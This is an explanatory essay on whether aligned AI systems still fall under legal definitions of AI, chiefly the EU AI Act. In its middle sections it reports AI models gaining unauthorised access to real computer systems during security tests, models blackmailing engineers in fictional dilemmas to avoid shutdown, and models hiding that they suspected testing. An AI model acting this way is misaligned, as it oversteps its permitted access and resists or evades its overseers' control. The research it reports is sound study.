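# Does Successful Alignment Make a System Less of an AI Under the Law?

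## What legal definitions of AI do, and what alignment changes

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to systems that meet the law's definition of AI. Many of those laws define AI by its independence, such as whether it acts with some autonomy, works without much human oversight, or goes beyond fixed rules that a programmer wrote. In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend, within limits they accept. A well-aligned system does what people ask and stops when told to. This raises the question of whether a law that regulates machines because they act on their own still covers one that reliably follows orders.

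An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software. Suppose a wholesaler uses two copies of one agent to book its freight. The copies are equal in size, ability and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The aligned copy follows the wholesaler's instructions, and when a manager cancels a booking, it leaves the booking cancelled. The misaligned copy keeps placing orders with one carrier against instructions, even after the manager has said no. If a legal definition covers the misaligned copy but not the aligned one, alignment has taken a system out of the law. If it covers both or neither, alignment has not changed whether that law applies.

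### Scope tests, duties, exemptions and defences

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a regulation's scope into what it covers, whom it binds, where it applies, and from what date. The definition of AI is normally part of the first. A scope test is any part of a law that determines whether the law covers a system or company at all. A duty is what the law then requires. An exemption releases some covered systems from some duties. A defence is an argument against liability that the accused party makes after someone alleges a breach or an injury.

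The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has several of these layers. Its definition of an AI system sets a very low bar for autonomy and covers a wide range of software. The Act then bans some practices outright and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to recruit staff or judge whether someone can repay a loan (Weitzel, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test before launch, keep event logs and design the system so that people can effectively oversee it. A system in one of these fields is exempt from these duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", but it remains an AI system under the Act, and its provider still has minor obligations such as registration.

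Suppose both agents are used in recruitment. The aligned copy accepts correction, which makes the oversight duty easier to meet. This helps with compliance but doesn't change whether the law applies, just as a restaurant with a spotless kitchen is still a restaurant under food law. Defences, too, matter only once the law applies. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, ties liability to whether any diligent method could have predicted the harm. The owner of the misaligned copy might plead that nobody could have foreseen its conduct, but the plea makes sense only if the law covers the system. Alignment could therefore affect whether a system legally counts as AI only where it changes something included in the scope test.

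The definition of AI is often only part of what determines whether a law applies. A handbook on legal definitions of AI from Aspen Digital, a US policy programme, traces nearly all current wording to four sources: a US defence act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the US Algorithmic Accountability Act (a bill on automated decisions) and the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. According to the handbook, whichever source drafters use, companion terms such as "developer", "high-risk system" or "consequential decision" often determine who has obligations. An agent can meet the definition of AI and still fall outside a law because it makes no "consequential decision". The exact wording also matters more in the United States than it once did. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' power to interpret unclear statutes, so Congress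 can no longer count on an agency to repair a loose definition.

### Alignment, control and predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes control, alignment and predictability, which people often treat as the same thing. Control is the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. Alignment is the extent to which the system pursues human instructions, intentions or values. Predictability is how well people can anticipate outcomes that matter, such as performance and safety.

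Control is the vaguest of them in practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that work on "loss of control" often doesn't define control. It also argues that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. For example, a well-meant freight agent with a bug could flood the booking system and leave the wholesaler without control. Conversely, a misaligned program is under control while it runs on an isolated computer that someone can readily unplug.

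*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that perform equally well on average, each scoring 62.5%, but differ in how predictable they are. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, so a simple curve forecasts quite well where it will fail. Another depends in the same way on fog, and two more depend on both. No simple formula fits the last two, and there may be no pattern to find. A passenger would prefer one of the four cars whose failures can be forecast. Similarly, an aligned agent may fail in places nobody expected, while a misaligned agent that always books the same carrier is easy to predict.

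*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building general AI more capable than people, treats autonomy and alignment as two axes but concedes that they are "not entirely independent". Obedient systems tend to be more predictable than autonomous ones. The worry that alignment makes a system less of an AI under the law is therefore partly right, and how much depends on what a given law means by words like "unpredictable" or "autonomous".

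### Four things a law may have in mind

Autonomy in the legal sense requires only some ability to produce outputs or act without a person controlling each step. The machine does not need goals of its own. Statutes and policy papers describe autonomy in wording that refers to four different things: the surroundings, individual outputs, goals and the absence of a supervisor.

A US definition of AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 includes systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances". "Unpredictable" describes the circumstances rather than the system. Storms close ports and carriers go bankrupt whether or not the booking agent is aligned, so alignment does not affect whether it meets this part of the definition.

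An aligned system's individual outputs can still be hard to predict. The British government's white paper on AI regulation picks out adaptivity and autonomy because together they can make it hard to "explain, predict, or control the outputs" of a system. Part of the difficulty is that people cannot easily tell how the system reached a result. Alignment rules out some outputs, such as a booking the manager has forbidden, but it leaves many others open, and users often want that. Someone who asks for an original marketing speech hopes for one they could not have predicted.

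*On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as people's inability to precisely and consistently predict a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. For example, a spectator at a chess match knows that the computer is playing to win but cannot predict its next move. The paper also offers a proof that a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, must be unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This argument is doubtful because predicting a decision doesn't always require the ability to make it. Someone who has seen a program answer the same question a hundred times can predict the next answer without being able to work it out. The paper's definition of unpredictability is still sound, and it explains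 why knowing that an agent is loyal does little to help an observer predict its next sentence.

The two agents do differ in their goals, since only the aligned copy pursues the wholesaler's. A scope test based on whose goals a system serves would therefore separate them solely by alignment. Which one it would cover depends on the drafting. Weitzel warns that wording about "human-defined objectives" could put rogue systems outside the law, whereas the original worry was that aligned systems might fall outside it.

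The last of the four is the absence of human oversight. The same US clause also requires that the system work "without significant human oversight". Real oversight is the power to review, override or stop a system, and alignment directly affects that power because only the aligned copy responds when the manager says no. Whether a manager is present, however, is a staffing decision, and reliability is a common reason for cutting the staff who watch over a machine. The aligned copy may well end up running alone all weekend while two people watch the misaligned one. Under a law that defined oversight only as the presence of people, the aligned copy would then count as the more autonomous. Oversight is also easy to fake. Weitzel notes that a developer could get round an autonomy requirement by having the system issue recommendations with such confidence that the average user simply approves them.

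### What a definition has to achieve

Higher law and good drafting practice limit which of these meanings lawmakers can choose. Schuett drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US sources and checked existing definitions of AI against them. He acknowledges that his verdicts are subjective.

| Requirement | Meaning | Basis | Do existing definitions of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
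| Not over-inclusive | Leaves out cases that do not need regulation, given the law's aim | Principle of proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Takes in the cases that do need it | Effectiveness | No |
| Precise | Anyone can determine clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | No |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
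| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort and only information that is typically at hand | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexible | Technical progress does not make it obsolete | Good legislative practice | Yes |

The more common complaint about legal definitions of AI is that they cover too much. Many include any system that can achieve goals, even a program that plays games. *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) describes a New York City task force on automated decision systems whose working definition, according to one city agency, might have included formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining what the city should oversee.

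Schuett illustrates under-inclusion with an example from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer. If AI means a system that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians is not AI, so the rules would miss an especially dangerous car. A misaligned agent could also fall outside the definition if a court measured success by the operator's goals. Limiting the law to complex modern systems can exclude simpler ones that cause harm. In 2020 British regulators replaced cancelled school exams with grades from an algorithm that used decades-old statistical methods, and senior officials resigned after a row over bias. For that reason O'Shaughnessy would start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires or where a harm is peculiar to complex systems.

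Schuett proposes that laws stop using the term "AI" to set their scope and instead name the technical approaches, applications and capabilities that create risk. His example is a law covering facial recognition systems for law enforcement that rely on supervised learning, a method that trains a system on labelled examples. He admits that each element is too crude alone. An industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, for instance, but only the robot needs much regulation. He answers the objection that courts handle vague words all the time by arguing that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is very vague, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it.

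A law based on Schuett's three categories would treat the two agents alike, a consequence he does not discuss. Both copies have the same training method, job and abilities. Alignment mainly changes a system's disposition, what it tends to do in ordinary use, and disposition is not one of his categories. The nearest thing to an exception is "automated decision-making", which he counts as a capability and defines as deciding without human involvement. Whether a system does this also depends partly on how the owner arranges the work.

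An older form of the worry concerns ordinary speech. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, used to say: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." Meyer, in *John McCarthy* (2011), heard him say it and gives the example of garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a program has finished with. It was once advanced AI and is now a routine that stops phones from freezing. Garson, in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found an anonymous version from 1985: "If you understand how it works, it isn't AI." If that were a rule of law, making systems reliable and well understood would take them outside the law's definition of AI. Schuett answers that the effect concerns what people generally call AI and need not affect a specific written definition. A statute's wording does not change when popular usage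 does. The problem arises mainly where a law uses the term "AI" without defining it.

### One hundred definitions

Weitzel collected one hundred policies, laws and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and 32 do not define AI. Eighteen of the hundred texts come from international bodies or multiparty agreements, and fifteen come from the United States. He found the texts through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches, then coded every word by hand and grouped the words by theme.

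Only 68 texts contain a definition, and about four out of five of those (54) mention autonomy or decision-making, the most frequent element. The machine or other material a system runs on and the word "system" itself each appear in 48 texts, learning or adapting in 46, outputs in 42, likeness to humans in 36, objectives in 33 and inference in 31. Seventeen texts name particular techniques.

Weitzel says he searched for enacted or adopted texts, but his appendix includes a Canadian bill, a Turkish proposal and a draft Kenyan strategy. Many other entries are non-binding national strategies, which have no scope test for a system to fail. The survey is therefore better evidence of how governments describe AI than of how often autonomy decides a case. Its most critical finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to cover a dollar-store calculator or a sundial, which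 "infers" the hour from the angle of the sun.

Weitzel is almost as unimpressed by autonomy itself. The usual phrase, "varying levels of autonomy", suggests that a small amount is enough. He reasons that autonomy here must mean that the user sets a goal without specifying every step, since there is no evidence that any electrical system has free will. Nearly all software is autonomous in that sense. For example, a person who asks a computer to show a full-screen picture of a dog leaves it to adjust more than two million pixels. By that measure, both freight agents are easily autonomous. The aligned copy still chooses search terms, compares prices and fills in forms without anyone dictating each step, and it would be of little use otherwise.

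Weitzel suggests two repairs. A law could require "substantial" autonomy, which he grants is still vague. That would reopen the question of whether the aligned copy is covered, because a court would have to decide how much a manager's ability to step in counts against its autonomy. Alternatively, a law for a particular field could name the decision at stake, such as "autonomy over termination" in employment. A court would then ask whether the employer had left the firing to the software, and the rule would cover an agent with that authority whether or not it was obedient.

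## How predictable aligned models are in practice

The worry that alignment takes systems outside the scope of AI law assumes that aligned systems are predictable. What they try to achieve is more predictable than how they do it.

### Predictable ends and unpredictable means

The people who build a chess computer, much like spectators, know that it is playing to win but cannot name its next move. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, people become more sure that it will win and less sure what it will play next.

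Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims only that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions. *On Controllability of AI* acknowledges that statistical forecasts can still beat chance, but that they would probably be least accurate when a very capable system meets a new kind of problem. Such forecasts are often enough for safety rules. Aviation regulators, for example, set a target for how often catastrophic failures may happen but don't require anyone to predict which flight will fail.

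As in the chess example, the wholesaler can expect the aligned freight agent to get a shipment to Hamburg by Friday at a fair price without knowing which carrier or route it will choose. That uncertainty matters more here than in chess, where every legal move is harmless outside the game. An agent with internet access has far more means available, including some that are crimes.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one reported by British government testers, to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated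 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An observer who knew the task would have predicted the models' goal but not expected the break-ins. Alignment includes staying within limits that people accept, so people need to be able to predict which means an aligned agent will not use.

### Consistency on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested how consistently current models perform on tasks that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that have different names, order or layout but the same logic. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

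Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for sixteen right answers out of sixteen. Suppose a model gets one question right on five of its six tries. Its single-try score on that question is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong answer, so its estimated chance of four right answers is 33%. The family score multiplies the results for the four questions, so it would be 33% even if the model got the other three right every time.

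| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since any small error rate compounds over sixteen tries. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had gotten it wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

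A model's errors are hard to locate in advance, even when they are consistent. Roughly half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model gets wrong on all six tries. Such a failure is predictable once someone has found it, but the model's answers to similar questions give little help in finding it. Among the top twelve models, between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure had only one question that the model got wrong, and it got the other three right every time. Human judgments of difficulty also mislead, since models tended to do best on the categories that people found hardest (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories). Other models' mistakes are sometimes a better guide. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

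Alignment would fix few of these errors, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. A perfectly aligned freight agent that misreads a container number will still send the wrong container. Safety filters also caused some of the inconsistency. They blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to these harmless questions, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Consistency in agents

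A misread picture is only one way for an agent to go wrong, because an agent also has to choose and order its steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its normal success rate survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
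- Predictability, in their narrower sense of the word, is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm the breach does.

The score for consistent results is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, because the score measures consistency rather than skill. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds on three.

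Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks. They set the models' adjustable randomness to zero wherever they could, but results still varied from run to run. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

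As in the chess example, agents tended to pick similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Tool failures and changed data formats had little effect, but rewording a request still disrupted many models, so the wholesaler might get a different result by writing "drop Tuesday's shipment" instead of "cancel Tuesday's shipment". The newest models broke rules much less often, and the most common breaches were wrong charges and refunds.

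The researchers asked each agent how confident it was only after it had finished, so the confidence scores come too late to predict what the agent will do. A manager can still use them to decide which bookings to check.

Neither study compares an aligned copy of a model with a misaligned one. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave alignment with human values aside and warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. The two studies do show that the alignment training developers now give their models leaves a lot of variation in the models' behavior.

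### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

Research on alignment training comes closer to comparing the two agents, because researchers train versions of one model differently and then compare their conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up on a finding at Anthropic that the previous year's Claude models, placed in fictional dilemmas as agents, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers now attribute this to a gap in the safety training. Most of that training was ordinary chat without tools, and the models' good conduct in conversation did not carry over to agent work.

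To reduce the misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a temptation very similar to the one in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text. But training on scenarios so close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

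A much smaller set of conversations worked better. In these, a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives careful advice. Training on them matched the best result on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and also improved the model's conduct in a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the advice, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values.

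Other experiments are less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about those values, together with stories of well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that improvements of this kind survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports nearly the opposite for a similar method. The documents' effects tended to vanish once the model had learned to reason, and on realistic chat and agent tests it made little difference whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so both results may be right, but the conflict between them makes it hard to forecast what a given round of training will achieve.

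*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Knowing only the last stage of a model's training is therefore not enough to predict how it will behave.

Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's research on how models work internally, gives the most pessimistic summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment shows that poor generalization isn't inevitable, but a developer can't assume that a model that behaves well on familiar tasks will do so on unfamiliar ones. OpenAI likewise says that its models may appear aligned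 in training and internal tests without being robustly aligned in use.

### Rules and judgement

Developers also disagree about what kind of predictability to aim for. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five broad values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as the magazine THE Journal reported in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, so a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The two companies differ in emphasis, since OpenAI also keeps some firm boundaries.

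Suppose the wholesaler forbids any booking above €5,000 without approval. On a Saturday night a storm closes a port, no manager answers the phone, and the only refrigerated transport available for a load of fish costs €5,200. An agent that sticks to rules lets the fish spoil. Anyone who had read the rule could have predicted this, even an insurer who had never dealt with the wholesaler. An agent that relies on judgement might pay the extra €200, or it might find a cold store until Monday. The wholesaler can reasonably expect it to act as a sensible employee would, but can't predict which sensible option it will choose.

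Rules let people predict a model's particular acts in situations the rule-writer foresaw, while good judgement lets them predict that the result will be acceptable even in unforeseen situations, provided they and the model have similar ideas about what is acceptable. Rules work better when outsiders must be able to check what happened, or when a single breach would do great harm. They help less when they conflict or don't cover the situation. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on habits from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about rogue machines. If so, an agent trained only on rules could be least predictable in situations the rules don't cover.

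The experiments with Claude suggest that developers can combine the approaches. Models that learned the reasons for resisting temptation resisted it more reliably than models that saw only the correct behaviour. So teaching a model why a spending limit exists may be a good way to make it respect the limit.

A language model that strictly obeyed its instructions would still not be a traditional program that runs on fixed rules. A programmer can write the €5,000 limit into the booking software, which will then reject any booking above it. A model that has only been told about the limit has to interpret it, for instance by deciding whether the figure includes tax. Aligning a model with rules narrows what it is likely to do but does not replace the way it works.

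### What a regulator could verify today

Suppose a law exempted aligned systems and the developer of the freight agent applied for the exemption. No existing test could show that the agent is aligned in general, but a regulator could check several narrower claims.

The easiest property to test is whether people can stop the agent. An inspector could withdraw its login to the booking system and see whether the bookings stop. The result would be useful, but a misaligned copy of the agent would also pass, because the booking system would block it whatever its goals were. To learn about the agent itself, the inspector would have to leave its access in place, tell it to stop and see whether it does.

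The regulator could then repeat such trials many times with varied wording, as Kelly and Rabanser did. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they release an agent from a trial, and that regulators could audit these criteria. The number of trials limits what the scores can prove. If an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical estimate. American aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for a regulator to verify by running an agent repeatedly. The choice of tasks also affects the results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge that marks them. Rabanser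 and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, agents looked worse at judging their own work than they were, because some of their confident, correct answers were marked wrong against a faulty answer key.

The tests would also have to be new to the developer. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail on Anthropic's test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A regulator who saw only the blackmail score would have greatly overestimated how well the model behaves. Kelly and colleagues guard against this by keeping 432 of their 544 questions private. A regulator could do the same and require the developer to hand over its training records.

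Outward behaviour may become a poorer guide as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors have less to read. Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe that activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method is promising for inspection, but it requires access to the model's internals, and its training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A regulator could use it to look for signs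 of trouble, but finding none would not prove that the model had no problems.

Any approval would also be short-lived. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make it misbehave in many others. A customer that retrains an approved agent on flawed records of its own could accidentally undo the alignment. Smaller changes can also matter. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An exemption would therefore have to specify the model version, instructions and tools it covers, and the regulator would need to repeat the tests whenever the developer or the customer changed any of them.

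## The EU AI Act's test of autonomy

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system by how people built it and what it can produce. No regulator can yet confirm that an agent is aligned in general, and the Act does not require anyone to do so before deciding whether the law applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025, divide the definition into seven elements and draw heavily on Recital 12, an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act.

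### The seven elements

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system infers from its input how to generate outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment, and it does so to pursue explicit or implicit objectives. Both of the wholesaler's freight agents meet this definition.

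| Element | What satisfies it, according to the Commission | The two freight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Running on hardware and software | Both do |
| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Both choose carriers and routes that nobody dictated |
| Adaptiveness | Optional, so a system can do without it | Makes no difference to either |
| Objectives | Goals that a developer encoded, or that people can deduce from the system's behaviour | The aligned copy pursues the wholesaler's goals; the misaligned copy favours one carrier |
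| Inference | Use of machine learning or logic-based techniques to build the system | Both went through machine learning |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Both write messages and make bookings |
| Influence on an environment | Effects on physical objects or digital spaces | Both change booking records and set cargo moving |

The copies differ only in their objectives, and either kind of objective is enough.

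Inference is the element that mainly distinguishes AI from other software. The Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to the building phase, when developers use techniques such as machine learning to produce the system. Not every element of the definition has to be present throughout a system's life. If a developer froze the aligned agent after training and made it always give the same answer to the same request, it would be more predictable, but it would still be a product of machine learning and would still meet the definition.

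Recital 12 excludes systems that simply execute operations based on "rules defined solely by natural persons." This exclusion doesn't cover the aligned copy, even though a person wrote the €5,000 spending limit it respects. The model interprets that limit, like any written rule, with abilities that came from training, so the agent as a whole isn't based solely on rules that people defined.

Even a system that reasons from human rules can count as AI. The Commission includes early expert systems, which apply knowledge that specialists have encoded to new cases. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of MYCIN, a 1972 program that made diagnoses from blood tests using rules taken from doctors. He describes such systems as highly explainable because their answers follow from the knowledge and logic that people put in. The Act can therefore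 cover a system even when people understand it very well. However, an expert system that reasons differs only slightly from an ordinary program that executes rules, and the guidelines' list of excluded software has led to a dispute over credit scoring.

### How little autonomy is enough

Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. The Commission describes a range from systems that perform every task through manually operated functions to systems that need no human involvement. The autonomy element excludes only systems designed to run solely with full manual involvement, such as a crane that moves only while someone holds a lever.

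Under the guidelines, a system has some independence if it can generate an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person supplied all the input. If the wholesaler types in the cargo, destination and deadline, and the aligned agent returns a booking with a carrier the wholesaler never named, the agent has acted with enough independence.

If a manager must also approve each booking before the agent sends it, the element is still met, because the manager checks the output but doesn't compose it. The agent would fail the test only if it could only send forms that the manager had filled in completely, and the wholesaler would have little use for such an agent.

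This is a very low threshold. A pocket calculator also gives an answer that its user did not specify, and Weitzel similarly complains that nearly all software is autonomous in this sense. The Commission nearly concedes this when it writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", because the ability to infer outputs gives a system its independence. In practice, the definition has to rely on its inference element to exclude the calculator.

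The Act also refers to what a system is "designed" to do, so running the aligned copy unsupervised for a weekend should not make it more of an AI system. The amount of autonomy matters later, when a provider plans human oversight and other safeguards.

### Unwanted goals and learning in use

An explicit objective is one the developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function for the system to minimise. An implicit objective is one that people can deduce from the system's behaviour or its underlying assumptions. It may come from the training data or the system's interaction with its surroundings. The misaligned agent's attachment to one carrier is an implicit objective that nobody wanted, and the Act's wording covers it. So EU lawmakers avoided the gap that Weitzel sees in definitions limited to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD had removed from its own definition.

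Recital 12 also separates a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends and describes in its instructions and sales material. The Commission's example is a company's virtual assistant. Its objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. A system's risk category under the Act depends heavily on its intended purpose. An agent sold for choosing between job applicants belongs in the recruitment category even if it developed a preference of its own during training.

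Adaptiveness means learning during use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. The word "may" in Article 3(1) makes adaptiveness optional. A developer might switch off such learning to keep an aligned agent from drifting, but the agent would still be an AI system under the Act.

### The case for a stricter meaning

A developer's lawyer arguing that the Act does not cover the aligned agent could start with ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology. Under the standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The standard describes other systems by how automated they are. Even a fully automated system, which completes its whole mission without help, is not autonomous by this definition if it cannot change that mission.

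The lawyer could add that engineers use this vocabulary and that the Commission cites the same standard when it explains inference. The lawyer could also point to the guidelines, which require a "reasonable" degree of independence, although Recital 12 does not use that adjective, and which recognise that human involvement can be indirect, for instance through automated controls that let people supervise a system. On this argument, an agent that takes its goals from the wholesaler and stops on command would be a highly automated machine under thorough human control, and so not autonomous.

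This is a serious argument, but the wording of the Act is against it. "Varying levels of autonomy" and "some degree of independence" describe something that systems can have in small amounts, whereas under the ISO standard a system below the top of the scale has no autonomy. The Commission cites the standard only on inference and explains autonomy in its own terms. Its remark about indirect involvement doesn't help the lawyer much, because the guidelines exclude only systems that operate with full *manual* involvement. Under the guidelines, an expert system has some independence when people have delegated a process to it and it produces a recommendation on its own.

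The OECD dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" from its definition because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy changes over time. The revised definition instead states that AI systems differ from one another in their autonomy. The EU kept the older phrase, but neither reading requires a high level of autonomy.

The OECD's 2024 explanatory memorandum better explains how autonomy and control fit together. It defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated autonomy to it and automated a process. A system's autonomy therefore comes from people delegating it, much as an employee's authority to sign contracts comes from the employer. The employer can withdraw that authority, but the employee still decides which contracts to sign. The memorandum adds that people can supervise a system at any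 stage of its life, and that its objectives can always be traced back to a person who began its development, although some systems develop sub-objectives of their own.

The ISO meaning would also leave the Act with very little to regulate. The Commission's examples of AI include an email spam filter, a robot arm that learns to grasp objects and a program that diagnoses illness. None of these systems has to change its own goals to work, and neither does software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, which the Act treats as high-risk.

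Even the misaligned freight agent might fall outside the strict meaning of autonomy. Its preference for one carrier came from training, and a system can have a bad goal without being able to replace it. The strict meaning would cover an agent that abandoned freight for a new goal, but it could miss one that had pursued the wrong goal from the start. It would therefore be a poor test even for a law meant only for misaligned systems.

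The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, which alone can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically. A court that gave real weight to the word "reasonable" could require somewhat more independence than the guidelines suggest. It would find it much harder to adopt the ISO meaning, because EU courts read a provision together with the rest of the law, and the Act's rules on human oversight would make little sense under that meaning.

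### Why human oversight cannot cancel autonomy

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
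- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

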